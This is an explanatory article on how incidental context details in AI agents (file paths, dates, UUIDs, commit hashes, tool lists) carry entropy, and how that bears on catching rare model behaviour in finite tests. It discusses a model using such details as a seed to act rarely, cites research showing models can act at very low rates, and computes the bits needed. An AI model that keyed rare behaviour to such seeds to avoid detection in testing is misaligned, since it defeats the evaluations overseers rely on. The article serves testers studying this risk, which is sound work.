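# Incidental details in AI agent and assistant contexts as sources of randomness

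## What a model reads besides the task, and why its variation matters

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In a product, its input is rarely just what a person typed, because the software around the model adds the date, the name of a folder, a request number, the contents of files and the output of commands. Many of these values are incidental details, meaning they could differ without changing what the person wants. A programmer who asks for a bug fix at 9:14 from a folder called "work" wants the same fix as one who asks at 16:40 from a folder called "projects".

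Incidental details matter to anyone who judges a model from a finite number of test runs. If part of a model's behaviour depends on details that change from run to run, a test covers only the values that happened to come up. Some details, such as random identifiers, practically never repeat. If a model applied a fixed rule to one of them, its choices would look random even though each was fully determined by the value, which is then called a seed.

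The context is all the text a model receives before it writes its next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it as the set of tokens included when the model generates output. Tokens are the pieces into which software splits text for a model. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

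### One request to a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The user types seven words asking for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex places a long list of other material before this request. The list includes general instructions and descriptions of the tools the model may call, including one that runs shell commands. Another message specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission. If the user has saved instructions for the project, Codex adds those too. It then adds a short note giving the current working directory (/Users/mbolin/code/codex5) and the shell (zsh).

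A harness is the software that builds a model's context, runs the commands the model generates and returns the results. Anthropic writes in the glossary for its coding agent, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The system prompt is the set of instructions that an application places at the start of the context. Claude Code sends its own system prompt ahead of the conversation on every request.

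In Bolin's example, the model's first output is a tool call to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the printed text to the context as a tool result, and queries the model again with the full context. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. New text is added after the old text, which stays unchanged, so a detail that enters at the second step is still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has since replaced the conversation with a summary to save space.

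Other tasks add more text to the context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six likely steps: running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading them, editing them and running the tests again. Test runners commonly print how long the tests took, and that figure is rarely the same twice.

Several details in Bolin's request had no bearing on the diagram. The path contains his user name and a folder called codex5, and the tool call and its result share an identifier that begins with call_8675309. A developer with a different user name and folder would have wanted the same diagram. The exact wording of the path is incidental, but the harness still has to include some valid path. The model's tool call repeats the working directory as the place to run the command, so deleting it might well break the task.

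Bolin's listing shows the data that Codex sends to OpenAI's server, which then converts it into the text that the model reads. The call identifier in that data might reach the model unchanged, in another form or not at all. The server also adds a system message whose content the client does not control. The outgoing request is therefore a good place to start looking for what varies in a context, but it doesn't show exactly what the model reads.

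Whether a detail is incidental also depends on the task, so no list of removable details will hold for every product. Anthropic's guide points out that agents use folder names, file sizes and timestamps as clues. A file called test_utils.py suggests a different purpose in a folder of tests than among the core source code, and a timestamp can hint at which file is relevant. When the README was last edited doesn't matter for drawing a diagram, but if the user asks which log file dates from last night's crash, the agent needs the timestamps to identify it.

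### Where two runs can diverge

Suppose a tester sends a model the same request twice and gets different results. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, were the same both times, so the difference came either from the system that serves the model or from something else in the input.

The machinery adds randomness mainly through token sampling. Google DeepMind's paper *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* explains that a model ordinarily computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. A separate sampling algorithm then draws one token from that distribution, and the process repeats with the drawn token added to the text. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and", and a random number determines which word is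 used.

The random number used to choose each token is generated outside the model. The model cannot read it before the draw and afterwards receives only the chosen token, which is added to the context for the next step. Two runs that start from identical text can therefore diverge, because each continues from the tokens it has already drawn.

The boundary has recently become a little less clear. Anthropic is adding a watermark to Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act. The watermark is a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. Anthropic explains that when the watermark is on, the randomness for each choice comes from the key and the few words before it, instead of from an arbitrary random number generator. The draw still happens in the serving software, but it now depends partly on the text. Anthropic extended the watermark to several older models in November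 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

To reduce randomness from sampling and study the input alone, testers have traditionally lowered the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour the most probable tokens more strongly as it goes down. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Some newer models also restrict the setting. According to Anthropic's release notes, code that sets the temperature can get an error from Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that some current reasoning models reject any value but the default.

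The input is easier to control than the sampler because the developer's own harness builds most of it. The more important difference for testing is that the model reads the input, so a changed file name or date can alter the probabilities the sampler draws from.

A tester can roughly separate variation caused by the serving side from variation caused by incidental details. Replaying one identical context many times shows how much spread the serving side produces. The tester can then change a single incidental detail and replay the context again. If the frequencies of different behaviours shift by more than that spread, the detail affected the behaviour. It may not have acted as a seed, though, because the model may have treated a date or a folder name as a clue, sensibly or otherwise.

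### Choices that only look random

Websites have long used a harmless form of pseudorandom choice to compare two versions of a page, showing each version to a share of users. Choosing at random on every visit would balance the groups, but the same person could see a green button on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. To keep the version consistent, a website can store each person's group in a database or compute it from something that stays constant for that person, such as a user ID.

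The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number or short string that changes when the text changes. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes the original scheme at Wish, an online marketplace. The software added a suffix to the user ID, hashed the result and kept the remainder after division by 100, which gave a whole number from 0 to 99. It then repeated this with a different suffix to get a second number. The first number decided whether the user took part in the experiment, and the second decided which version the user saw. In an experiment that includes half of all users and shows 20% of those the old page, a user with the numbers 31 and 12 takes part and sees the old page, a user with 31 and 64 sees the new one, and a user whose first number is 77 stays out.

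Once the ID exists, nothing in this procedure is random. The same user gets the same page on every visit, and an engineer who knows the ID and the rule can work out the assignment in advance. Yet across many users, the groups are as balanced as if they had been assigned by coin toss. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) calls for assignment that is "deterministic, as good as random" and independent of the assignments in other experiments. To make assignments independent, the software combines the ID with an extra value, called a salt, before hashing. Meta generates a random 64-bit salt for each advertiser's test, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), so that knowing a user's group in one test doesn't help predict their group in another.

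In these systems the user ID (with the salt, where there is one) is the seed. Anthropic gives another example of the idea, a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who later compares the moves with the digits of pi could work out where they came from.

The scheme fails if the seed does not vary. If every visitor had the same ID, they would all see the same page, however good the hash function. The scheme depends on how unpredictable the seed is across visitors, or across runs of a model. Engineers call this unpredictability entropy and measure it in bits. A long random identifier has more entropy than any test could use up, while a shell name that is nearly always zsh or bash has very little.

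### What a finite test can miss

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability *p* in each run, and a tester makes *m* independent runs. One run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

A test of 1,000 runs has about a 9.5% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. With 10,000 runs the chance rises to about 63%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 30,000. A product that handles a million requests would show the behaviour about 100 times. This is already a problem when the behaviour is an ordinary fault, such as a coding agent occasionally deleting a file it should have kept.

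The formula requires independent runs, and incidental details can break that condition unnoticed. Suppose two models each show a behaviour in one run out of 10,000. In the first, the behaviour depends only on the sampler, so every context carries the same small risk. In the second, it depends only on an incidental detail, so one value in 10,000 always produces the behaviour and the others never do. If each test run gets fresh, realistic details, the two models look alike and the formula holds for both.

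Many test set-ups, however, start each run from the same machine image, with one user name, one folder and perhaps a frozen clock. This makes no difference for the first model, and 1,000 runs still give a 9.5% chance of catching the behaviour. For the second model, 1,000 runs with the same value are equivalent to one run, so the chance falls to 0.01%. The second model's behaviour is easier to reproduce, though. If it ever appears in a log that preserves the full context, replaying that context will bring it back every time, whereas the first model will probably behave normally on the replay.

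Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and most sensitivity to incidental details is likely to be noise. Still, there is some reason to take the second case seriously. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reported that frontier models instructed to act at a very low rate could do so more accurately when the context held a random-looking value. The researchers had asked for the actions, which were harmless, so the study is evidence that models have this ability, not that they choose to misbehave.

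Holding incidental details constant during testing makes results easier to reproduce, but it also narrows what the test covers, unless the finished product holds the same details constant for its users. In that case, test and deployment match, and those details can no longer serve as a seed in either. How far a developer can take this depends on which details vary enough between runs to matter, and which of them the harness can omit, fix at one value or replace with a less variable form without causing the tasks to fail.

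## How many bits of randomness each kind of detail carries

A fair coin toss carries one bit of entropy. Ten tosses carry ten bits, since they have 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and a value that is equally likely to be any of *n* possibilities carries log₂(*n*) bits. For most details in a context, some values are more likely than others. A company's agents might spend half their time in one folder and the other half in four others. In that case, there are two useful ways to count the bits in the folder name.

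### Average surprise and the best single guess

Say the folder is "app" in half of all runs and "api", "web", "docs" or "infra" in an eighth of runs each. A value with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise when it turns up, which makes 1 bit for "app" and 3 bits for each of the others. Shannon entropy is the average surprise over all runs:

H(X) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*) = ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits

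Min-entropy counts only the surprise of the most likely value, whose probability is *p*_max:

H_min(X) = log₂(1/*p*_max) = log₂(2) = 1 bit

The best single guess at the folder is "app", which is right half the time, so the folder has a min-entropy of 1 bit. If a value has a min-entropy of H bits, none of its possibilities has a probability above 2^−H. The two measures agree when all possibilities are equally likely, and otherwise min-entropy is lower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses min-entropy in its rules for devices that generate random numbers, and its 2018 *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* presents it as a deliberately conservative choice.

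Shannon entropy is useful for measuring how much variation a set of logs contains overall. Min-entropy matters more for judging whether a fixed rule could use the detail to make choices that look evenly distributed, because the rule makes the same choice every time a very common value appears.

### Across which runs?

An estimate of how many bits a detail carries is meaningful only for a stated set of runs. NIST defines entropy relative to what a person knows before seeing the value, so the same detail can have different entropies for two people. The user name in a folder path might carry a dozen bits across all customers of a coding agent, but it carries none for a customer whose agent always works under one name.

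Details also change at different rates. A harness may issue one identifier per request and another per session. A user's home folder and a project's repository address usually stay the same, as does the version string until the developer ships a new release.

When a tester reruns a saved task, the randomness between runs depends on what the tester saved. A complete context replayed word for word has zero entropy, even if it contains dozens of random identifiers, because each identifier has the same value in every run. If the tester saved a machine image and an instruction instead, the harness rebuilds the context for each run, so clock readings and session identifiers can change.

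The time at which a run starts can carry fewer bits of randomness in testing than in deployment. If users start runs evenly through the day, the time to the second has 86,400 possible values and carries 16.4 bits. A nightly test that launches all its runs in the ten minutes after 2 a.m. uses only 600 of those values, or 9.2 bits. The test covers 0.7% of the start times that users produce, and none in working hours, even though the times in its logs still look varied.

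Engineers who build random-number hardware face a similar problem, because a device can produce a long, unpredictable sequence and still begin with a similar sequence each time it powers up. An entropy estimate from one long recording would then be too high. NIST therefore requires 1,000 restarts with 1,000 samples from each, arranged in a grid with one restart per row. The laboratory estimates the entropy along the rows and down the columns, each of which holds the samples from the same position in every restart. The device receives credit for the lowest of the row, column and initial estimates, and it fails if either the row or column estimate is less than half the initial one.

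An agent's transcript is like one row of that grid. Its identifiers may all differ from one another yet be the same in every rerun. A tester can check this by comparing the contexts from a hundred reruns position by position, like reading down the grid's columns.

### What a UUID contains

Some details have a published format whose specification sets an upper limit on their entropy. The most common example is the UUID, a 128-bit identifier that software usually prints as 32 hexadecimal digits with four hyphens. *RFC 9562* (Davis, Peabody and Leach), the internet standard for the format, defines eight versions. Six of the 128 bits mark the version and the general layout, which leaves 122 for everything else.

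A version 4 UUID contains 122 random bits. Among a billion such UUIDs, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 10^19, so if a tester sees the same one twice, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

Version 7 starts with a 48-bit timestamp, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, and fills the other 74 bits with random data. The timestamp makes the identifiers sort by age, which helps databases. Among runs that start on the same day, it carries at most 26.4 bits of entropy, because a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds. The other 74 bits can also carry less than 74 bits of entropy, because Davis and colleagues allow software to use up to 12 of them for a finer clock reading and others for a counter. docs.rs' *uuid7 0.6.2*, the documentation of a Rust library, describes a layout with a 42-bit counter and 32 random bits. The counter starts at a random number in each new millisecond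 and then goes up by one, so identifiers from separate runs still differ almost as much as fully random ones. Within one run, two identifiers from the same millisecond differ unpredictably only in the last 32 bits.

When a harness shortens a UUID to its first eight digits, the remaining randomness depends on the version. In version 4, those digits are 32 random bits. In version 7, they are the top 32 bits of the timestamp, which change only once every 65.5 seconds. They take about 1,318 values over a day, or 10.4 bits, and two runs that start within the same minute will often have the same short identifier.

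Other UUID versions can carry much less randomness. Version 5 computes the UUID from a namespace and a name, so within one namespace it varies only as much as the name does. Version 1 combines a clock reading with an address that usually belongs to the machine, so on one machine nearly all the variation comes from the clock. The Nil UUID is all zeros, and software can use it to show that no identifier exists. If a harness printed the Nil UUID in half of its runs and a version 4 UUID in the rest, the field would have a Shannon entropy of 62 bits and a min-entropy of 1 bit.

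All these figures depend on a sound random-number generator. A test program that seeds its generator with the number 42 on every run will produce the same UUIDs in the same order, so they add no entropy between runs. Davis and colleagues also tell implementers to reseed the generator after events such as a process fork, when a running program splits into two copies. A test set-up that clones a running machine could have the same problem.

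### Bits for common details

The table applies the two measures to details an agent might read. The entries for user name and document length use distributions invented only to illustrate the calculation.

| Detail | Runs compared | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUID version 4 | A new identifier in each run | 122 | 122 |
| UUID version 7 | A new identifier in each run, starts spread evenly over one day | up to 100.4 | up to 100.4 |
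| Time of day to the second | Starts spread evenly over the day | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Time of day to the minute | Starts spread evenly over the day | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Date | All runs on one day | 0 | 0 |
| Date | Starts spread evenly over a year | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Seven-character commit hash | A different commit in each run | at most 28 | at most 28 |
| User name | Half the runs under one automated account, half spread evenly over 128 developers | 4.5 | 1 |
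| Document length in characters | A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 characters | 12.0 | 11.3 |

A commit hash identifies a saved state of a project in Git, the version-control program. Each character is one of 16 hexadecimal digits and carries at most 4 bits, so seven characters carry at most 28. Actual projects provide far fewer. If an agent's runs start from any of 500 commits, the hash carries at most 9 bits. If a test always starts from the same commit, the hash carries no bits.

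For the user name, the automated account has a probability of ½ and contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Each developer has a probability of 1/256, and together they contribute ½ × 8 = 4 bits, for a total of 4.5 bits. The min-entropy depends only on the automated account's probability, so it would stay at 1 bit even if the company hired a thousand more people and that probability didn't change.

For a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the Shannon entropy is about log₂(4.13*σ*) and the min-entropy about log₂(2.51*σ*). Doubling *σ* adds one bit to each, so even a poor guess at how much document lengths vary gives a usable estimate.

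Adding up the rows would overstate the total because details often overlap. A version 7 UUID already contains the time, so a clock reading from the same moment adds nothing. Log lines from a single run also overlap. If a second timestamp falls one to eight seconds after the first, with each whole-second gap equally likely, it adds 3 bits rather than another 16.4.

### How many bits a rare event needs

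A fixed rule can only sort the values of a seed into groups, such as "act" and "don't act". If the seed has *b* bits and all its values are equally likely, each value has a probability of 2^−*b*, and the rarest event that a rule can produce is the one that happens on a single value. For an event of probability *p*, the seed therefore needs

*b* ≥ log₂(1/*p*)

An event that happens once in 1,000 runs carries about 10 bits, with 13.3 for one in 10,000, 16.6 for one in 100,000 and 19.9 for one in a million.

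A rule that relies only on a clock showing hours and minutes can make an event as rare as one in 1,440, by picking a single minute of the day. It can only approximate a rate of one in 1,000, because picking two minutes raises the rate to one in 720. If the clock also shows seconds, the rule can make an event as rare as one in 86,400, which is slightly more common than one in 100,000.

Shortening a random identifier achieves much less. Eight digits of a version 4 UUID still carry 32 bits, nearly twice what a one-in-100,000 event requires. A developer would have to cut the identifier to two digits, or 8 bits, to get below what a one-in-1,000 event requires, and an identifier that short would not reliably distinguish items.

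### Rare values in details that hardly vary

The formula above assumes equally likely values. Without that assumption, a low entropy does not show that a detail is harmless.

Suppose 999 runs in 1,000 use the shell zsh and the remaining one uses another shell called fish. The Shannon entropy of the shell name is 0.011 bits and its min-entropy is 0.0014 bits. Seeing fish carries about 10 bits of surprise, the same as seeing a particular value of a uniform 10-bit seed, but it happens so rarely that it adds only 0.01 bits to the Shannon entropy. Min-entropy depends only on the probability of zsh, the most likely value.

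Dates have the same property. The 29th of February occurs once every 1,461 days, and ordinary software faults sometimes appear only on that day. In the user-name example, each developer accounts for one run in 256, so an agent that misbehaved for only one developer would look almost flawless in the company's overall statistics.

Low entropy does make such cases easier to test, because the tester can list the possible values and try each one, which is impossible for a 122-bit identifier. In 1,000 runs sampled from normal use, there is a 37% chance that the fish shell never appears, but a tester who knows that some users have it can set it in the first run. The same approach works for the 1,440 minutes of the day. A thousand runs at random times cover about half of them, and covering all of them takes about 11,300 runs on average, but a schedule with one run per minute needs only 1,440.

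For a detail with few values, a tester needs to know every value, including the rare ones, and how often each occurs. Logs give only part of that list. A value missing from 10,000 logged runs could still occur in up to about three runs out of 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rule can use a detail to tell some runs from others unless the detail has the same value in every run, both in testing and in use.

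### Hashes pass on variation but add none

A file's SHA-256 hash, a common type of checksum, is 256 bits long and usually appears as 64 random-looking hexadecimal digits. NIST calls a string "full entropy" if its entropy equals its length, and a hash can have far less. If a configuration file exists in four equally common versions, its hash has four possible values and carries 2 bits of entropy.

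Since the same input always gives the same hash, four inputs can produce at most four hashes, and if two inputs happen to share one, some of the variation disappears. For any fixed function *f*,

H(*f*(X)) ≤ H(X)

and the same holds for min-entropy. NIST applies this limit to the functions that smooth out the output of random-number hardware. However good the function, the entropy of its output is at most that of its input.

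Git computes a commit's hash from the project's files, its history, the author, the message and the time of the commit. A harness that makes a new commit at the start of each run will therefore produce a new hash each time, even if every file is identical. If only the time differs, the hash carries no more randomness than the commit time.

If a developer removes a file's hash but leaves the full file in the context, the context loses no entropy, only a compact, random-looking form of it. But if the model never opens a large database, the database's checksum may be the only trace of its contents in the context, and leaving out the checksum removes that variation completely.

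### Even choices from uneven details

Document lengths follow a bell curve, and user names are distributed even less evenly. The leftover hash lemma, a standard result in cryptography, gives the number of almost perfectly random bits that a hash function can extract from an unevenly distributed value.

In words, take any value with at least *m* bits of min-entropy, and pick a hash function at random from a suitable family without regard to the value. If the output is sufficiently shorter than *m* bits, it is almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, even to someone who knows which function it came from. Barak, Dodis and colleagues (2011), in *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited*, give a version which, for a family *H* of functions with *v*-bit outputs, comes to

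SD((*h*(X), *h*), (U_*v*, *h*)) ≤ ½ √(2^(*v* − *m*))

Here *h* is a random member of *H*, and U_*v* stands for *v* fair coin tosses. SD is the statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The family *H* must be universal, meaning that for any two different inputs, at most 1/2^*v* of its functions map both to the same output.

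A version 4 UUID has 122 bits of min-entropy, so a 17-bit output is within one part in 10^16 of perfectly even. The document length in the table has 11.3 bits, enough for one coin toss that is fair to within 1.4 percentage points. The time to the second has 16.4 bits, so a 10-bit output is guaranteed only to be within 0.054 of even, which is too imprecise for an event meant to happen once in 1,000 runs. Halving this distance takes two more bits of min-entropy, so a 10-bit output within 0.0001 of even takes about 35. Barak and colleagues note that no method that must work for every source can do substantially better.

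A detail can be unsafe even when the lemma's guarantee is weak, because the lemma assumes nothing about the source beyond its min-entropy. For example, someone who knows that runs are equally likely to start at any second of the day could divide the number of seconds since midnight by 100 and keep the remainder. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, which is a multiple of 100, every remainder is equally likely.

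It also matters that the function is chosen at random, because any fixed rule that turns strings of *n* bits into a single bit gives the same output for at least half of them. A source limited to those strings can have *n* − 1 bits of min-entropy while the rule's output never changes. Similarly, a test scheduler that starts a run every ten seconds produces 8,640 start times a day, or 13.1 bits, but the last digit of the seconds is always the same. A rule that depended on that digit would look constant in the test even though it would vary among users.

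What an observer knows about a value reduces the number of random bits it can provide. *Leftover Hashing Against Quantum Side Information* (2010) shows that a hash function can extract roughly as many bits as the value's min-entropy given the observer's knowledge, H_min(X|E). If the observer knows the exact millisecond when a version 7 UUID was generated, this min-entropy is at most 74 bits, however long the period the runs span.

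A tester can use logs to estimate Rényi entropy of order 2, which is closely related to min-entropy. It equals −log₂ Σ *pᵢ*², where the sum is the probability that two independent runs show the same value. For the five folders, that probability is 0.31, which gives 1.7 bits, between the min-entropy of 1 bit and the Shannon entropy of 2 bits. According to *Universal Hashing for Information Theoretic Security* (2014), the paper that gave the lemma its name used this measure instead of min-entropy.

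A tester can estimate how many bits of randomness a detail carries by counting how many pairs of runs have the same value. A thousand runs contain 499,500 pairs, and if none match, the value probably carries at least 17 bits, provided its possibilities are about equally likely. A thousand runs are too few to distinguish a 20-bit identifier from a 122-bit one, so the tester has to look up the format of longer values or read the code that generates them.

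### When a detail could act as a seed

To be usable as a seed, a detail needs entropy, and its value must also reach the model in readable form before the model produces the output that depends on it. A request number that stays in the network software doesn't affect what the model reads, however random it is. Document length is less clear-cut, because the model gets the text but no character count unless a tool prints one. If the model could judge the length only to the nearest 1,000 characters, the 12.0 bits in the table would shrink to about 2.1.

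The value must also vary across the runs in question. A session identifier that is new for every user of the product may be constant in the test harness, for instance because a programmer hard-coded a placeholder.

Finally, the task must not determine the value. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, the task number carries 9 bits across the whole set but none once the tester has picked a task. In symbols, H(X|T) = 0, where T is the task. The length of a contract that the user wants summarised also carries no bits once the task is fixed. If a rule depended on that length, rerunning the task would produce the fault every time or never. A session identifier or a start time, however, can change while the contract and the instruction stay the same.

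## What applications and model interfaces add to the context

Applications add text about the machine, the project or the date to the context, even when the user types only a single line. Coding agents add the most, because they work in a user's files and need information about where they are running.

### Claude Code

Claude Code starts each request with text that rarely changes. According to Anthropic, the system prompt and tool definitions come first, then the project's instructions, then the conversation.

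The standard system prompt contains at least one detail that differs between users. Claude Code keeps notes in a memory directory, and the prompt includes that directory's path. By default, it is an absolute path in the user's home folder, ending in a name derived from the repository's location on disk. According to Anthropic, the path differs across users, machines and checkouts, which are separate copies of the same repository. (A setting moves it out of the system prompt and into the first user message.)

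If a developer always works in the same folder, the path may stay the same for months. But if an automated test system copies the repository into a new, randomly named folder for every run, the random name will appear in the system prompt and again in the working directory that Claude Code includes a little later.

Some of the directory's contents also reach the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first, of a file where Claude saved notes during earlier work. The usual detection formula requires independent runs. If a tester reruns a task on the same machine without clearing this file, the runs may not be independent, because notes from the first can enter the context of the second.

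The conversation opens with the working directory, platform, shell and operating system version. These change only when the user moves to another folder or machine, switches shells or updates the operating system.

Claude Code also takes a snapshot of the project's Git status at startup. The snapshot includes the current branch and recent commits, so it can change when someone commits between sessions. If it lists commit hashes, as Git's own listings normally do, each new commit adds a short random-looking string. If an agent commits its work at the end of every run, the next run will get a different snapshot unless the tester resets the repository.

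Developers can also use Claude Code's machinery through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming library that starts with a minimal system prompt unless they choose the standard one. Anthropic notes that sessions with the minimal prompt or a custom one start without the Git snapshot. A tester who runs the agent through the SDK with default settings is therefore testing a different context from the one terminal users get.

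### Text that arrives during a session

Claude Code keeps adding text as the session goes on. Anthropic calls these additions system reminders, and they go into the conversation rather than the system prompt. Some are stable, such as the project's instruction files and the rules for crediting Claude in commit messages. Others depend on what has happened so far. For example, Claude Code adds a note if a file changes on disk after Claude has read it, and a prompt to update the task list if Claude hasn't touched the list for several turns.

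The first of these reminders can depend on timing. A user who saves a file while the agent is working may trigger a note that would have arrived one step later, or not at all, if the agent had been slower. The note's presence and position vary between runs, even though it contains no random number.

A hook is a script that the user sets to run at certain points, such as after a tool call, and it can add almost any text to Claude's context. A company's hook might add a build number or the current time, and Anthropic's general documentation can't list such values.

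Claude Code also gives the model the names and descriptions of the skills (saved sets of instructions) and sub-agents available to it. A sub-agent is a separate instance of the model that handles part of a task in its own context. These lists depend on what the user has installed.

Two otherwise identical sessions can start with different tool lists because one server was slow to connect. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an MCP server may still be connecting when the agent sends its first request. With tool search, the default on supported models, Claude Code keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation and makes tools that arrive later available on demand.

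The order of the tools can also vary. Bolin reports that a bug in the first version of Codex's MCP support made it list tools in an inconsistent order. If all orders of ten tools were equally likely, the order alone would add nearly 22 bits of randomness.

New releases of Claude Code typically change the system prompt or the tool definitions. Updates download in the background and take effect at the next launch, so a week of test runs can span several versions unless the tester turns automatic updates off. Within a session, Claude Code normally records the system prompt on the first request and reuses it until it replaces the conversation history with a summary (compaction).

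The opening of a Claude Code session probably contains neither a random session identifier nor a clock showing seconds. Anthropic's caching documentation states that parallel sessions in the same directory build matching prefixes, and the server can reuse earlier computation only where the opening text matches exactly. Either detail would break that match. A date usually would not, because sessions that run side by side usually share it.

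### Codex's environment block

Codex describes the user's machine in a short block of text near the start of the context, and its developers have changed the block's contents several times. The code change *Add environment_context* introduced a version whose underlying data structure had fields for the working directory, information about the Git repository, and the rules on approvals and sandboxing, which limits the files and network connections a command can use.

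In January 2026, the developer Ahmed Ibrahim cut the block down to the working directory, the folders Codex may write to and the shell, according to the change note attached to *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md*. The permission rules moved to a separate message. In Bolin's example from later that month, the resulting block contains only a working directory and a shell.

In February, *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* made Codex add the local date, in year-month-day form, and the name of the time zone to the context. If Codex can't determine the local time zone, it uses the UTC date and gives the zone as "Etc/UTC". It treats a new date or zone as an update to the environment, so a session that continues past midnight can receive a second date.

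*Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex repository, contains the developer's own test of this change. A saved log entry is timestamped 21:39:50.737 UTC on 26 February 2026. The message inside it, which is the text written for the model, gives the shell as zsh, the date as 2026-02-26 and the time zone as America/Los_Angeles, with no time of day. Measuring variation from whole log entries would therefore include a millisecond timestamp that the model never read.

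The time zone matters for testing because servers often run on UTC. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on a website about Codex, gives the example of an issue tracker opened at 9 p.m. Pacific time on 4 June, when it is already 5 June in UTC. In summer, a test machine on UTC and a user in California have different dates for seven hours of every day.

In June 2026, the Codex developers merged four more changes that add reminders of the current time and a clock tool for the model to call. The changes went into alpha versions, which are early test releases. Vaughan argues that a date typed by the user is fragile because it covers only the first turn and is lost when Codex summarises the conversation or starts a sub-agent. When the feature is on, the model gets new clock readings during a session, which are useful for scheduling work but add variation that the date alone did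 not.

In less than a year, the block lost its permission rules and gained a date and time zone. A tester who relies on Bolin's January example would miss the date, so an inventory of a context needs a version number.

### Another agent, and the dates in chat assistants

Google's Gemini CLI is a coding agent with public source code. In late 2025, its opening message contained the day of the week, the date, the operating system, the working directory and a listing of its contents. It also contained the path of a temporary directory, whose name was a SHA-256 hash of the project folder's path. The hash looked random but added no variation beyond the folder path, which the model could already read.

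All three agents give the model the working directory, but they handle dates and identifiers differently. In May 2026, a contributor to another open-source agent proposed a setting, off by default, that adds the time, precise to the second, and the time zone.

Chat assistants usually have no folder or shell to describe, so the date is often the main incidental detail in their system prompts. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4 in its chat apps, from May 2025, gives the current date through a placeholder named currentDateTime, which the app replaces with a real value. The name suggests that the value also includes the time of day, but the published text doesn't show its format, so readers can't tell whether two conversations on the same afternoon begin with the same text.

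Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this easier to check. They come with a chat template, a small program that turns a structured list of messages into the single text the model reads. The template for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, inserts the current date in year-month-day form. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the application supplies another date, so an application that never sets it gives the model the same date in every conversation. This default keeps runs consistent, but it gives the model the wrong date for working out what a user means by "next Friday".

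### Identifiers that usually stay in transport

Agent software produces far more identifiers than the model reads. Engineers use them to match a request with its response or to follow one task across several services. Most are in HTTP headers, which are fields sent alongside the request body that holds the text for the model.

Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes two identifiers for each request to Claude. Claude Code can generate a UUID and send it in a header, and Anthropic's server assigns an identifier beginning with req_, which Claude Code learns only from the response. Neither is part of the text that Claude Code writes for the model. Another UUID, which links all the events that follow a single user prompt, goes to the monitoring system.

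Monitoring data also includes session identifiers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code attaches the identifier by default to spans, the records of individual steps in a trace. It keeps the same identifier when a user resumes a session and creates a new one when the user forks it, which continues the conversation as a separate copy. Anthropic does not list the identifier among the details that open the conversation.

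Trace identifiers can reach the context more easily. A trace records one piece of work as it passes through several programs, and its standard format includes a 32-digit hexadecimal identifier. When a company turns tracing on and connects Claude Code directly to Anthropic's servers, Claude Code sends the identifier with each model request, in a header that the model doesn't receive. But Claude Code also puts the identifier in an environment variable, a named value that the shell commands it runs can read. If Claude runs a command that prints all environment variables, perhaps to find out why a build fails, the tool result adds the identifier to the context.

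Tracing is off by default, so only some installations have this route. If a company turned tracing on in production but not in its test environment, an ordinary debugging command would return a random identifier only in production.

MCP sessions also have identifiers. In the 2025 versions of the protocol, a server reached over HTTP could assign one when the connection opened, and the client returned it in a header with later requests. The model doesn't receive the identifier unless the server's developer includes it in a tool result or an error message.

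Files on disk can expose identifiers that the harness keeps out of the context. Claude Code saves each conversation as a plain text file that includes the server's request identifiers. An agent that opens one of these files, for example because a user asks what went wrong yesterday, reads all the identifiers in it.

### Identifiers that the model needs

Claude Code deliberately gives the model some identifiers. When a sub-agent finishes, the result includes a line of text with its identifier, which the main agent needs to resume that sub-agent later. Anthropic notes two exceptions, the built-in Explore and Plan agents, which run once and return no identifier. An example identifier in the monitoring documentation is the letter "a" followed by 16 hexadecimal digits, which would provide up to 64 bits of randomness if all the digits were random.

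Claude Code can also run a workflow, a script that coordinates many sub-agents. Each run has an identifier beginning with wf_, which engineers can use to track the run in monitoring data and which also appears in the tool result that Claude reads.

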